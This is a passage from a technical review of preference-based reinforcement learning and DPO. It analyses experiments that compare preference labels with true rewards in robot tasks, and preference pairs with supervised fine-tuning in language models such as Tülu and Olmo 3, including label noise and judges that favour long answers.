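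BRL beat the reward model on seven of the nine datasets. Xu and colleagues suggest that BRL's labels preserve more information, because in a related test those labels separated preferred from rejected steps by 1.6 to 1.9 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the reward model's. But the size of the separation can't be the whole explanation, because dividing every reward by five doesn't change how policies rank. It can, however, affect algorithms that weigh the reward against a penalty for unfamiliar actions.

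### Preferences made from numerical rewards

The Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA), from Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, trains the policy directly. In its basic form, a judge compares two actions in the same state, and the loss is

−log σ( α ( log π(better action | s) − log π(worse action | s) ) )

This is CPL's loss for one-step clips, without the regulariser. For longer clips, DFA adds up the log-probabilities of all the actions.

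Khorasani and colleagues prove that this loss can lead to the same policy as soft actor-critic (SAC). They assume a Bradley–Terry judge who compares actions by their soft Q-values. The soft Q-value of an action is the expected return, including SAC's bonus for unpredictable behaviour, if the agent acts optimally afterwards. With unlimited comparisons of every pair of actions, the loss is lowest at

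π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a) / α) / (sum of the same term over all actions)

where β is the judge's consistency. SAC aims for this policy when the weight on its bonus is α/β.

For the one-step CPL example, where pulling was worth 2, waiting 1 and pushing 0, the formula gives the same 66.5% chance of pulling when α and β are both 1. A judge who is twice as consistent would raise it to 86.7%, as would halving the bonus. A developer who wants a particular bonus therefore has to know how consistent the judge is. In tasks with several steps, the Q-values depend on the bonus, so the judge and the learner must also agree on its weight.

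The published proof cancels two sums that need not be equal, but the conclusion is still correct. As with DPO, the loss is lowest when the policy predicts the judge's win rates, and the policy above does so for every pair. The harder requirement is that the judge must know how well the best policy would do after each action.

In the main experiment, a program generated the preferences. For each pair, it took a state from the agent's stored experience and the action the agent had chosen there, then took a second action from the most similar stored state. It labeled the action with the higher Q-value in the first state as preferred. The program made 256 pairs for every update.

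Khorasani and colleagues compared DFA with SAC on six control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, over 10 million steps and five runs. They report that DFA matched or beat SAC, with scores that fluctuated less during training. On one task, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, DFA learned a good policy, but they could not find settings that let SAC learn anything.

The DFA paper concludes that "numerical rewards can be dropped without losing performance". The experiment can't support this, because the preference labels were based on Q-values from networks trained on numerical rewards. Both agents received the reward at every step and differed only in how they used it to update the policy. The labels also don't fit the theorem. The action with the higher Q-value was always preferred, as it would be by an infinitely consistent judge. For such a judge, the formula puts all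 the probability on the best action.

The baseline may also have been weak. Both agents stored only 20,000 steps of experience, whereas the original SAC experiments stored a million. A small memory could explain some of SAC's instability, and comparing pairs of actions may simply be a good way to cope with it.

### A hidden reward and 500 annotators

Khorasani and colleagues' second experiment does hide the reward from DFA. An agent moves for 20 steps on a 5-by-5 grid, where about half the cells contain a random positive or negative reward. Each move has a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. Simulated annotators compare whole episodes by their true return, making errors according to the Bradley–Terry model. DFA learned faster and scored higher than two-stage RLHF with PPO, and it came close to PPO trained on the true reward.

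Each label, however, was the majority vote of 500 annotators. A single annotator comparing returns of 5.0 and 5.1 is right 52.5% of the time. A panel of 500 therefore casts about 262 correct votes on average, with a standard deviation of 11, and its majority is right about 87% of the time.

| Gap in return | One annotator | Majority of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | about 54% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 87% |
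| 0.2 | 55.0% | about 99% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | over 99.9% |

A drawback of the vote is that it makes the panel almost noiseless. Like the noiseless judge in the earlier choice between policies A and B, the panel would prefer the policy with the lower mean return. The grid probably contains few such lopsided gambles, but other tasks might contain more.

The number of labels also differed. The reward model in two-stage RLHF trained on 5,000 pairs of episodes, or 10,000 in a second version. According to the published settings, DFA received one new pair in each of 100,000 updates, which amounts to 10 to 20 times as many labels and a total of 50 million simulated votes. DFA's advantage may come from this extra feedback as much as from avoiding a reward model.

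Khorasani and colleagues report the same pattern on larger grids, including a 20-by-20 grid with a single annotator per pair, so the result may not depend on the panel. Their theorem doesn't explain the pattern, because the version for whole episodes treats each episode's probability as separately adjustable. No policy can adjust these probabilities separately when chance affects where the agent goes, as with the sticky drawer.

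### Labels that contain the true reward

In nearly all these tests, a scripted teacher labels the preferences using the true reward, which the experiment is supposed to do without, and researchers then score the policy by that same reward. The labels therefore have none of the errors people make when they misunderstand the task or overlook a detail, and they reflect nothing that the score leaves out. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an unrealistic way to train, because preference learning is meant for tasks where nobody has written such a reward.

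These experiments can still show how much information remains when a program reduces numerical rewards to comparisons. In Xu and colleagues' tests, enough remained in four of nine datasets to recover the score of an agent trained on the true reward. People may not supply the same information as a program. In the 2017 experiments, their comparisons were sometimes half as efficient as the program's and sometimes equally efficient. On Ant and Enduro, they worked better than the program's comparisons or better than the reward itself.

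Adding random errors to a scripted teacher makes its labels less reliable, but they are still based on the same reward. A person who values smooth movement over fast movement disagrees with the official score consistently, so more labels from that person will move the policy further from what the score rewards. The agent may then score lower because it learned exactly what the person wanted.

### Benchmarks that hardly need a reward

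A matching score can also mislead because the task was too easy to test the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on recorded behaviour with deliberately wrong rewards, either zero at every step or the true reward with its sign reversed. On many standard datasets, the agents still learned to perform well.

Offline algorithms are pessimistic by design. They treat actions that are missing from the data as bad, because the data has no record of where those actions lead. For example, an episode with Hopper, a one-legged robot, ends when the robot falls, so recordings from a competent agent consist mostly of upright hopping. A new agent must also keep hopping to stay among familiar states for a long time. Since the recorded robot moved forward as it hopped, the new agent does too, and scores well without any useful reward.

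Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found a similar problem in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In many offline benchmarks, a trivial reward, such as the same constant for every step, was enough for good performance. They concluded that these benchmarks are poor tests of learned rewards, though earlier researchers had used some of them for this purpose. They picked out a subset where the reward matters and added new tasks.

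Researchers can measure how much the preferences contribute by training a third agent on a constant reward. Suppose that agent scores 90, the preference-trained agent scores 95 and the reward-trained agent scores 100. The preferences then account for only half of the 10 points that the true reward adds, even though the preference-trained agent reaches 95% of the reward-trained agent's score.

Xu and colleagues used D4RL but report no agent trained on a constant reward, so we can't tell how much their scores on Hopper's medium-expert data depended on a reward. BRL scored 97.6 there, and training on the true reward scored 97.7. The reward clearly mattered on Hopper's medium-replay data, where training on the true reward led to a score of 94.1 and training on the preference labels led to only 28.5. The same uncertainty about the reward's effect applies to the human-label results for P-IQL and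 Preference Transformer, because those agents learned from the same family of datasets.

### Preferences against true rewards on exploratory data

To avoid this problem, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*) mainly used recordings of agents that explored 16 simulated tasks without any task reward. Imitating the typical behaviour in these recordings therefore achieves little.

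FB-PbRL first trains a network on recordings that nobody has labelled yet. The network learns which states tend to follow each action under many different policies. It describes every state by a list of a few hundred features and a task by a list z of the same length. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the products gives the state's score for that task. A policy trained alongside the network takes z as input and is trained to reach states with high scores.

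With true rewards, z is the reward-weighted average of the features. FB-PbRL instead fits z to preferences, using a Bradley–Terry loss to give preferred clips higher scores than rejected ones. It can then fine-tune the whole network on the same labels. Yang and colleagues describe this as learning without a reward model. No separate network predicts rewards, but z defines a reward for every state, so the method falls between the direct and two-stage approaches.

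A scripted teacher labelled 2,000 pairs and declared a tie when their returns were close. The competing methods received 10,000 steps with their true rewards. The table gives the average return over four tasks in each domain. FB uses the same starting network but calculates z from true rewards.

| Domain | FB, true rewards | Best method with true rewards | Preferences, no fine-tuning | Preferences, fine-tuned |
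|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 386 | 626 | 424 | 645 |
| Walker | 720 | 720 | 533 | 699 |
| Quadruped | 562 | 619 | 663 | 826 |
| Point mass | 399 | 671 | 69 | 501 |

On two of the four domains, the fine-tuned agents beat every method that used true rewards. But those methods used the rewards only to identify the task and did no fine-tuning, so part of the advantage may come from the extra training. Fine-tuning FB on the true rewards would have been a fairer comparison.

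The column without fine-tuning removes that advantage, although its 2,000 pairs came from a separate test and weren't restricted to the same 10,000 steps. (Its Cheetah figure is the mean of the four published task scores, which differs from the published average of 344.7.) Without fine-tuning, agents trained on preferences scored higher than those trained on true rewards on Cheetah and Quadruped, but scored lower on Walker and almost failed on Point mass. Point mass requires the agent to reach one corner of a square, and the exploring agents rarely visited some corners. Comparing clips provides little information about a goal when few of the clips come near it. The fine-tuned agent scored 928 for the top-left corner and 51 for the bottom-right.

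Average returns fell by 14% to 24% on the three domains tested when a separately fitted reward model replaced the direct search for z and fine-tuning stayed the same. Yang and colleagues attribute such losses to reward models that fit their labels but give most states middling scores, which hides the differences between states that are needed to train the policy.

### How many labels, and how noisy

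On the Quadruped tasks, reducing the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered FB-PbRL's return by only about 10%. The network has already learned how the robot moves, so the labels are needed only to find the few hundred numbers in z. In the 2017 experiments, a network that began with no knowledge of the task needed 700 labels for simple robots and thousands for Atari games.

FB-PbRL also tolerated labeling errors. With 20% of labels flipped at random, its return on Quadruped declined gradually and stayed above that of every other offline preference method tested. This may be because it had more labels than it needed. Flipping 20% of labels turns a 60% win rate into 56%, which shrinks the margin over 50% to 0.6 of its former size. For close comparisons, the learner then needs about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many labels for the same precision. Two thousand noisy labels are therefore worth about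 720 clean ones, and FB-PbRL could manage with far fewer than that.

However, random flips are mild noise because they affect easy and hard pairs alike and, unlike errors that always favour the same kind of behaviour, cancel out over many labels.

Yang and colleagues also used existing human labels for three robot-hand and robot-arm datasets. On these datasets, they compared FB-PbRL with DPPO, a direct method, and with LiRE, which learns a reward from ranked lists of clips.

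| Dataset | DPPO | LiRE | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen, human demonstrations | 76.3 | 4.5 | 70.2 |
| Turning a pen, cloned behaviour | 75.1 | 14.4 | 89.0 |
| Pressing a button | 50.4 | 70.0 | 71.2 |

FB-PbRL's lead mostly disappears with human labels on the first and third datasets. The researchers attribute this on the first dataset to its small amount of recorded behaviour. None of the three comparisons includes an agent trained on the true reward, so they don't show how much using human labels reduces performance.

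### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can compare two camera images of a robot and pick the one where the robot is closer to finishing the task. It never receives the simulator's reward, so it avoids the main objection to scripted teachers. It makes mistakes, and often it can't choose between the images.

Wu and colleagues measured both problems with five open models. They took pairs of frames from a recording of a successful attempt and counted the later frame as the better one. The prompt told the models to abstain when in doubt.

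| Frames apart | Abstained | Accuracy when they answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

When frames are nearly identical, the models answer about 24 of every 100 questions, and 9 of those answers are wrong. When frames are far apart, they answer about 72, nearly all correctly. Their errors therefore depend on how different the images look, as a Bradley–Terry judge's errors depend on the gap in return. These accuracies probably overstate the models' ability, because a successful attempt moves steadily towards the goal. Two attempts that failed in different ways would be harder to rank.

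The SPEAR method trains a small network to predict whether the model will answer a question about a pair, and then favours pairs that are both answerable and informative. On a drawer-opening task, SPEAR reached 30% success after 960 questions, while RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that picks pairs at random, needed 1,640. The model answered a similar number of questions with each method, 676 for SPEAR and 729 for RL-VLM-F, so most of the reduction came from avoiding abstentions.

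Across six Meta-World tasks, SPEAR's final success rate averaged 88.9%, compared with 65.1% for RL-VLM-F. PEBBLE, which alternates between training a reward model and a SAC agent, reached 51.4% with labels that a scripted teacher derived from the true reward. Labels based on the true reward thus did not guarantee success, although the methods differ in more than their labels.

SPEAR starts training on a numerical reward and switches to preferences once that reward stops producing improvement. A vision-language model writes the reward as a short program based on measurable distances, such as that between gripper and handle. In tests with a simulated labeller on the drawer task, the success rate was 24.8% without the starting reward or extra exploration, 67.0% with the starting reward but no extra exploration, and 88.3% with both. The experiment didn't include an agent trained on the true reward,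 so it doesn't show how much better one would have done.

Wu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm from scratch, with a small vision-language model as the judge. The arm learned to open a drawer after 720 comparisons, open a window after 660 and push a ball after 500. The drawer task took 18,200 steps of about one second each, or about five hours of movement, and a person had to put the object back after every episode.

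Faster models can handle some of the labelling. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that only measures how well an image matches a description such as "open the door". It needs less than 0.01 seconds per label, while a large vision-language model needs about 5 seconds and would take more than a day to answer 20,000 questions.

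These quick labels are too inaccurate to use alone, and agents trained only on them failed. Ghosh and colleagues therefore check each label against the reward model being trained. They keep the label if it largely agrees with the model's prediction, and reverse it if the model gives it a probability below 0.1%. They send some of the pairs in between to a more reliable judge, whose answers also improve the quick labeller.

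On eight Meta-World tasks, this method matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer labels from the reliable judge, which the paper doesn't identify in its main experiments. In a separate test with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the method matched RL-VLM-F with half as many Gemini labels. A quick labeller already trained on opening doors also helped with drawers, where 2,500 reliable labels were as effective as 25,000.

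### When the true reward is the weaker signal

Many robot tasks have a true reward that is correct but nearly useless for learning, such as 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. All failed attempts score 0, but a person can still tell which one got further.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compared preferences with true rewards on a simulated task where a robot must put two objects into the right containers in the right order. Few of the recorded attempts succeeded, and a policy that imitated all of them succeeded 4% of the time. Adding successful new attempts raised the success rate to 9%. A method that estimated each action's value from success labels and completion time reached 17%, while policies trained on a reward model of overall preferences reached 73% to 79%.

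On a second task, placing a nut on a peg quickly, overall preferences had no such advantage. The robot's success rate was 0.67 to 0.73 with preferences, compared with 0.71 for imitation with successful attempts and 0.75 for the value-based method. The recordings already contained many successes, so the success label was informative.

People can also find it hard to say which of two attempts is better overall. In one of the real-robot tasks, the arm has to move toast onto a plate with a spatula. One attempt might use the bare gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Torne and colleagues let people name the qualities that mattered to them and compare the attempts on each one separately. For 295 pairs of toast attempts, people gave 1,477 labels under 41 different names, in about half the usual time per label.

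A reward model learned to score each quality, and the policy took all the scores as inputs during training. Over four real-robot tasks, this method outperformed the next-best one by 38 percentage points. On the nut task it reached a rate of 1.19. The recordings showed fast placements only on the left peg and slow ones on the right, but the policy learned to place the nut quickly on the right. A single preference for the better attempt doesn't separate speed from the choice of peg, so the policies trained on overall preferences never got faster than the recordings.

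## What preference pairs add to supervised fine-tuning of language models

For language models, researchers usually measure the value of preferences by comparing them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Papers use the name SFT for three different baselines, so the claim that DPO beats SFT can mean three things.

### Three kinds of imitation

Demonstration SFT trains a model on good answers from people or stronger models. It normally comes just before preference training, so a model's scores before and after DPO let us compare DPO with demonstration SFT alone. The later score also reflects new prompts, new text and extra training, so the preference pairs may account for only part of any improvement.

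Preferred-answer SFT trains on the preferred answer in each pair and discards the rejected one. It uses the same prompts and preferred answers as DPO, so comparing the two methods helps isolate what the rejected answers contribute.

Budget-matched SFT replaces the preference stage with more imitation training on the same budget. DPO processes both answers in every pair, so an SFT run with the same compute could train twice on each preferred answer or once on two new demonstrations per pair. If the budget is labelling time, it allows fewer new demonstrations, because people can usually compare two answers faster than they can write one.

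All three baselines are limited by the SFT loss, which is lowest when the model reproduces the mix of answers in its data. If 10% of the examples contain an unsupported claim, a model that imitates them perfectly will make such claims in 10% of its answers, and more training only brings a model closer to that rate. A preferred answer, like a preferred robot clip, may also be only slightly less bad than the rejected one, and its text alone doesn't show which part made it preferred.

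In their original DPO experiments in 2023, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to imitate the preferred answers in an Anthropic dialogue dataset, then trained it further with DPO. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers, DPO's won more than half the time, while those from supervised fine-tuning alone did not. CPL also outperformed imitation in robot tasks. Later experiments test whether preference pairs still help with stronger models and with weaker data.

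### How two mediocre writers can teach a better one

Suppose a model checks its arithmetic in 80% of its answers and rambles in 10%. We try to improve it with answers from two weaker models. The better of the two checks its arithmetic in 60% of its answers and the worse one in 40%, and both ramble in 30%. Each pair contains one answer from each weaker model, and we always label the better model's answer as preferred.

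In 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6), only the preferred answer contains a check. In 16% (0.4 × 0.4), only the rejected answer does. An answer with a check is therefore preferred to one without by odds of 36 to 16, or 2.25. At β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when the student's odds of checking rise by the same factor, from 4 to 9, a probability of 90%. Rambling is equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so DPO doesn't change how often the student rambles.

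| Training | Answers with a check | Answers that ramble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% |
| SFT on the better model's answers | 60% | 30% |
| SFT on the worse model's answers | 40% | 30% |
| DPO on the pairs, β = 1 | 90% | 10% |

With unlimited pairs of this kind, and a network flexible enough to fit them, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (p_better(y) / p_worse(y))^(1/β)

where p_better and p_worse are the probabilities that the two weaker models give to answer y. Only their ratio matters, so faults that the two models share cancel out.

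The ratio also amplifies differences unrelated to quality. Suppose the better model used bold type in 60% of its answers and the worse one in 40%. At β = 1, a student that initially used it in 80% would end up using it in 90%. A smaller β makes the change larger. At β = 0.1, the odds of bold type would grow more than 3,000-fold, although training usually stops before reaching this optimum.

### Pairs of weak answers

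*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, wrote an average of 5.9 per answer before further training. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, making almost every word a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. SFT on answers with nine headings also overshot, producing an average of 24.6.

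For the next test, the researchers used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after removing all answers from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Preferred-answer SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO finished 8.4 points ahead of SFT on the larger model, but mostly because SFT lowered the model's score by 7.8 points. Training on preference pairs raised the score by only 0.6 points, so a comparison that left out the model's score before training would greatly overstate the value of the pairs.

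Geng and colleagues also trained the 8B model on pairs in which it had written the preferred answers itself and the 3B model had written the rejected ones, so no preferred answer could be better than what the 8B model already produced. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3 with DPO, fell to 62.7 with SFT on the same preferred answers, and fell to 63.2 with the labels reversed. The gain is small, but the drop with reversed labels suggests that it depended on which answer the labels favoured.

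Their largest experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model built on Llama 3 that had already been fine-tuned on demonstrations. Qwen 2.5 3B generated the preferred answers to the prompts in Tülu's preference dataset, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B generated the rejected ones.

| Test | Tülu before | Writer of preferred answers | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.1 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
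| School maths (GSM8K) | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 69.2 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 90.5 | 84.4 |
| Average of 11 tests | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 |

Tülu's average matched the 63.0 it reached with its original preference data, for which GPT-4o had scored answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters. On MATH, the model that wrote the preferred answers was twice as accurate as Tülu, so Tülu could have improved by imitating them. The IFEval result is better evidence that Tülu learned from the difference between the paired answers, because that model scored 7 points below Tülu and Tülu still gained 7. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised Tülu's average by 2.1 points, although the model that wrote the preferred answers scored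 11.4 points below Tülu.

SFT on a Qwen model's answers improved Tülu only when that model was stronger than Tülu. DPO with the 3B model's answers as the preferred ones improved Tülu more than SFT on the 72B model's answers. This comparison is somewhat biased towards DPO, because Geng and colleagues used the best DPO dataset for each Qwen model, and because Tülu had already been trained to imitate answers from people and GPT-4o, which left less for further SFT to add.

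They also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of d numbers to choose between two labels. Two teachers, both weaker classifiers than the student, label each example. Training moves the student's weights towards those of the better teacher and away from those of the worse one. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, then for d above 2,000 at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of teachers can improve the student.

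However, the improvement may be tiny, and the proof doesn't show that imitation would fail. If all three classifiers make unrelated errors, training on the pairs can raise the student's accuracy to at most 80.2%. Briefly imitating the better teacher could raise it to 81.8%, because mixing two classifiers with different errors cancels some of each one's errors. Both methods lower accuracy if they run too long, imitation towards 70% and training on pairs towards 57%. Pairs have a clearer advantage when the teachers share errors, such as the rambling in the earlier example, and two models from the same family probably share many.

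### Olmo 3 before and after DPO

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published the data, code and intermediate models for a family of language models at two sizes. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. All were trained with SFT on more than two million examples, then DPO on at most 260,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning. The Think models' pairs came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and a small one, Qwen3 0.6B. The Instruct data added longer conversations and pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

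Each cell gives the score after SFT and the score after DPO.

| Test | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 57.6 → 62.7 | 66.2 → 70.7 | 7.2 → 20.4 | 8.2 → 23.3 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 57.9 → 60.6 | 70.5 → 74.5 | 18.0 → 28.4 | 30.6 → 51.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 | 20.0 → 18.8 | 35.4 → 49.6 |
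| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.9 → 74.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 | 67.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 |
| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 20.8 → 24.7 | 33.1 → 37.0 | 16.5 → 20.7 | 23.7 → 28.5 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 77.9 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 | 81.7 → 82.0 | 87.7 → 87.3 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected) | 43.9 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 | 21.8 → 43.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 |
| Safety | 65.8 → 67.7 | 64.8 → 65.3 | 89.5 → 89.9 | 92.1 → 88.9 |

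All four models improved at maths, logic and chat, but hardly improved or got worse at general knowledge and following exact instructions. The Instruct models gained the most, and they often had much to learn by imitation. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3 32B scored 21.3 on AIME 2025, compared with 7.2 and 8.2 for the models it was helping to train. On ZebraLogic, Qwen scored 28.4, while the larger Instruct model rose from 30.6 to 51.1. Imitating Qwen is unlikely to explain that gain, although some of the preferred answers came from other models.

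These before-and-after scores compare DPO only with demonstration SFT. For an early version of the 7B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues also ran SFT on the preferred answers. This SFT lowered the score on every one of ten tests and reduced the average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO raised the average to 72.9. Here too, more than half of the 8.4-point gap between the two methods comes from the drop SFT caused.

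Unlike in the weak-answer experiments, the preferred answers came from a much stronger model, with an average of 83.2. The researchers suggest that imitation failed because these answers were worse than the examples in the earlier SFT stage. If so, the result may not apply to models that have had less or poorer SFT.

DPO also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point than SFT alone. On the 7B Think model, the average score was 70.1 after SFT, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 with DPO between the two. The DPO model was also more likely than the SFT model to solve an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts, so DPO did more than make the model consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

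### Where pairs add little or do harm

Preference pairs are a poor substitute for demonstrations when the available answers are both excellent and alike. If the two writers in the earlier example checked their arithmetic 95% and 94% of the time, DPO at β = 1 would raise the student's rate from 80% to only 83%, while imitating the better writer would raise it to 95%.

Geng and colleagues measured the effect with 21 datasets, one for each possible pair of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's results after DPO improved as the average gap between preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on two of the datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72B model, while the rejected ones came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. The preferred answers became less likely during both runs,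 which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Geng and colleagues think this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than those of the model being trained, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

The Olmo team had a similar problem when it replaced the models behind an older preference dataset with stronger ones. The new pairs raised an early 7B Instruct model's average from 51.9 to 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the old data. The average rose to 57.4 when the team included answers from weak models and always rejected the worst answer. Combining these pairs with pairs from a large and a small Qwen model raised it to 60.4.

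**Noisy labels.** ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, and some users click without reading. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe such a user with a number η between 0 and 1. If a share p of people would prefer answer A, the user picks A with probability

0.5 + η × (p − 0.5)

A user with η = 1 chooses as carefully as the wider population, and one with η = 0 chooses at random. When p is 0.8 and η is 0.5, the user picks A 65% of the time. The reward gap that DPO infers drops from 1.39 to 0.62, so DPO still favors A, but less strongly. If every user chose at random, DPO would have nothing to learn. Preferred-answer SFT would still imitate a random half of the answers, which could help if they were good.

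Cai and Li propose showing each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Someone who picks the stronger model's answer only half the time is probably not paying attention, and developers can leave out that person's labels. The simplest version assumes that the stronger model is better by the same amount on everyone's questions, so a careful user whose questions both models answer equally well would look careless.

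Disagreement over labels did little harm in the Tülu experiment. On 80.5% of pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the rule that the larger model's answer is better. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead of the rule's lowered the average only from 63.4 to 62.9.

The answers in preference pairs don't have to resemble those of the model being trained. Tülu, which is built on Llama, gained more from Qwen's answers than from those of two small Llama models. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because the answers also differed in quality. Sampling answers from the current model during training can bring further gains for reasons other than familiarity.

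Pairs are less suited to teaching new facts. DPO multiplies the odds that a model already gives to a statement, so if those odds are one in a million, a factor of 2.25 makes almost no difference. Imitation can raise them to match the examples. On PopQA, which often asks about little-known people and things, Qwen's pairs raised Tülu's score by only 2.1 points. They left the PopQA score of another model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, unchanged at 23.6, while its MATH score rose by 4.7 points.

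Olmo 3 gained 4 to 5 points on PopQA after DPO, more likely because it recalled more of what it already knew or attempted more questions than because it learned new facts. The larger Think model already scored 33.1 before DPO, while the model that wrote the preferred answers scored 30.7.

**Skills the pairs don't target.** *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how well Olmo 3 judges sources after each training stage, with about 7,680 trials per stage. One score measured the model's sensitivity to whether a source's description of its methods made sense. It was 0.44 after SFT and 0.39 after DPO, then rose to 0.53 and 0.61 with reinforcement learning. A similar score for spotting fabricated statistics stayed at 0.02 through DPO. These results support only the conclusion that this DPO stage didn't improve the skill. They don't show whether pairs aimed at judging sources would.

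Ettinger and colleagues found that scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, and more training sometimes lowered them. The AIME 2024 score was still rising at that point. Adding more programming prompts lowered programming scores, so developers can't assume that adding pairs for a skill will improve it.

### Judges that reward length

Language models that judge chat benchmarks tend to favour long answers, so DPO can raise a model's scores by making its answers longer without making them better. If preferred answers are usually longer than rejected ones, length raises the ratio of an answer's probability among preferred answers to its probability among rejected ones, just as checking the arithmetic does. DPO favours answers with a high ratio, so it can make answers longer than the preferred ones, whereas SFT on the preferred answers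 only trains the model to match their length.

AlpacaEval 2 therefore also reports a corrected win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) gives both figures for two 3B chat models before and after DPO.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 14.3 → 34.9 | 13.8 → 29.4 |
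| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.8 → 34.8 | 20.2 → 31.4 |

By this measure, length accounts for about a quarter of Qwen's raw gain and none of Llama's. The judge may have other biases, such as one toward a certain layout, that correcting for length doesn't remove.

Developers can also limit length differences in the training data. Before filtering, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in one-fifth of Olmo 3's GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in one-fifth of the pairs from the large and small Qwen models. For the Instruct models' chat data, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens.

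The filter lowered scores on maths tests, where longer answers help, but the team almost always preferred the shorter answers in informal trials. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model trained with the filter performed better than the one trained without it. The researchers suspect that concise answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit during reinforcement learning.

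## Direct methods against a learned reward model in language models

In theory, DPO and two-stage RLHF lead to the same policy if the policy network can represent the best policy and the reward model can represent the true reward. Developers can't count on either condition, and the two networks may differ in what they can represent. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT work paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

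In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) ask which method does better when one or both networks can't represent the right answer. They score each policy by the RLHF objective, using the true reward instead of a reward model's score. They first assume perfect training and unlimited labels from a Bradley–Terry judge, so that mis-specification is the only source of error.

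### Four cases in one example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A and B each have a true reward of 1, and C has a true reward of 0. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, and β is 0.1. The best policy splits its answers evenly between A and B and scores 0.959, while the reference model scores 0.667.

Shi and colleagues then limit what a network can represent. A limited reward model must score C exactly halfway between A and B. A limited policy must do the same with its implicit rewards, so the probability of C is always the geometric mean of the other two. This can happen if a network's internal description of C is the average of its descriptions of A and B. At β = 0.1, their example gives these scores:

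| Network with the limit | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Policy | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Reward model | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Both | 0.667 | 0.667 |

**When the policy is too weak**, the reward model learns the correct scores, and reinforcement learning looks for the best policy it can reach. The policy can't avoid C while treating A and B equally, so it almost never answers C but gives one of the other two, say A, more than 99.99% of the time. The lost variety adds a penalty of 0.110.

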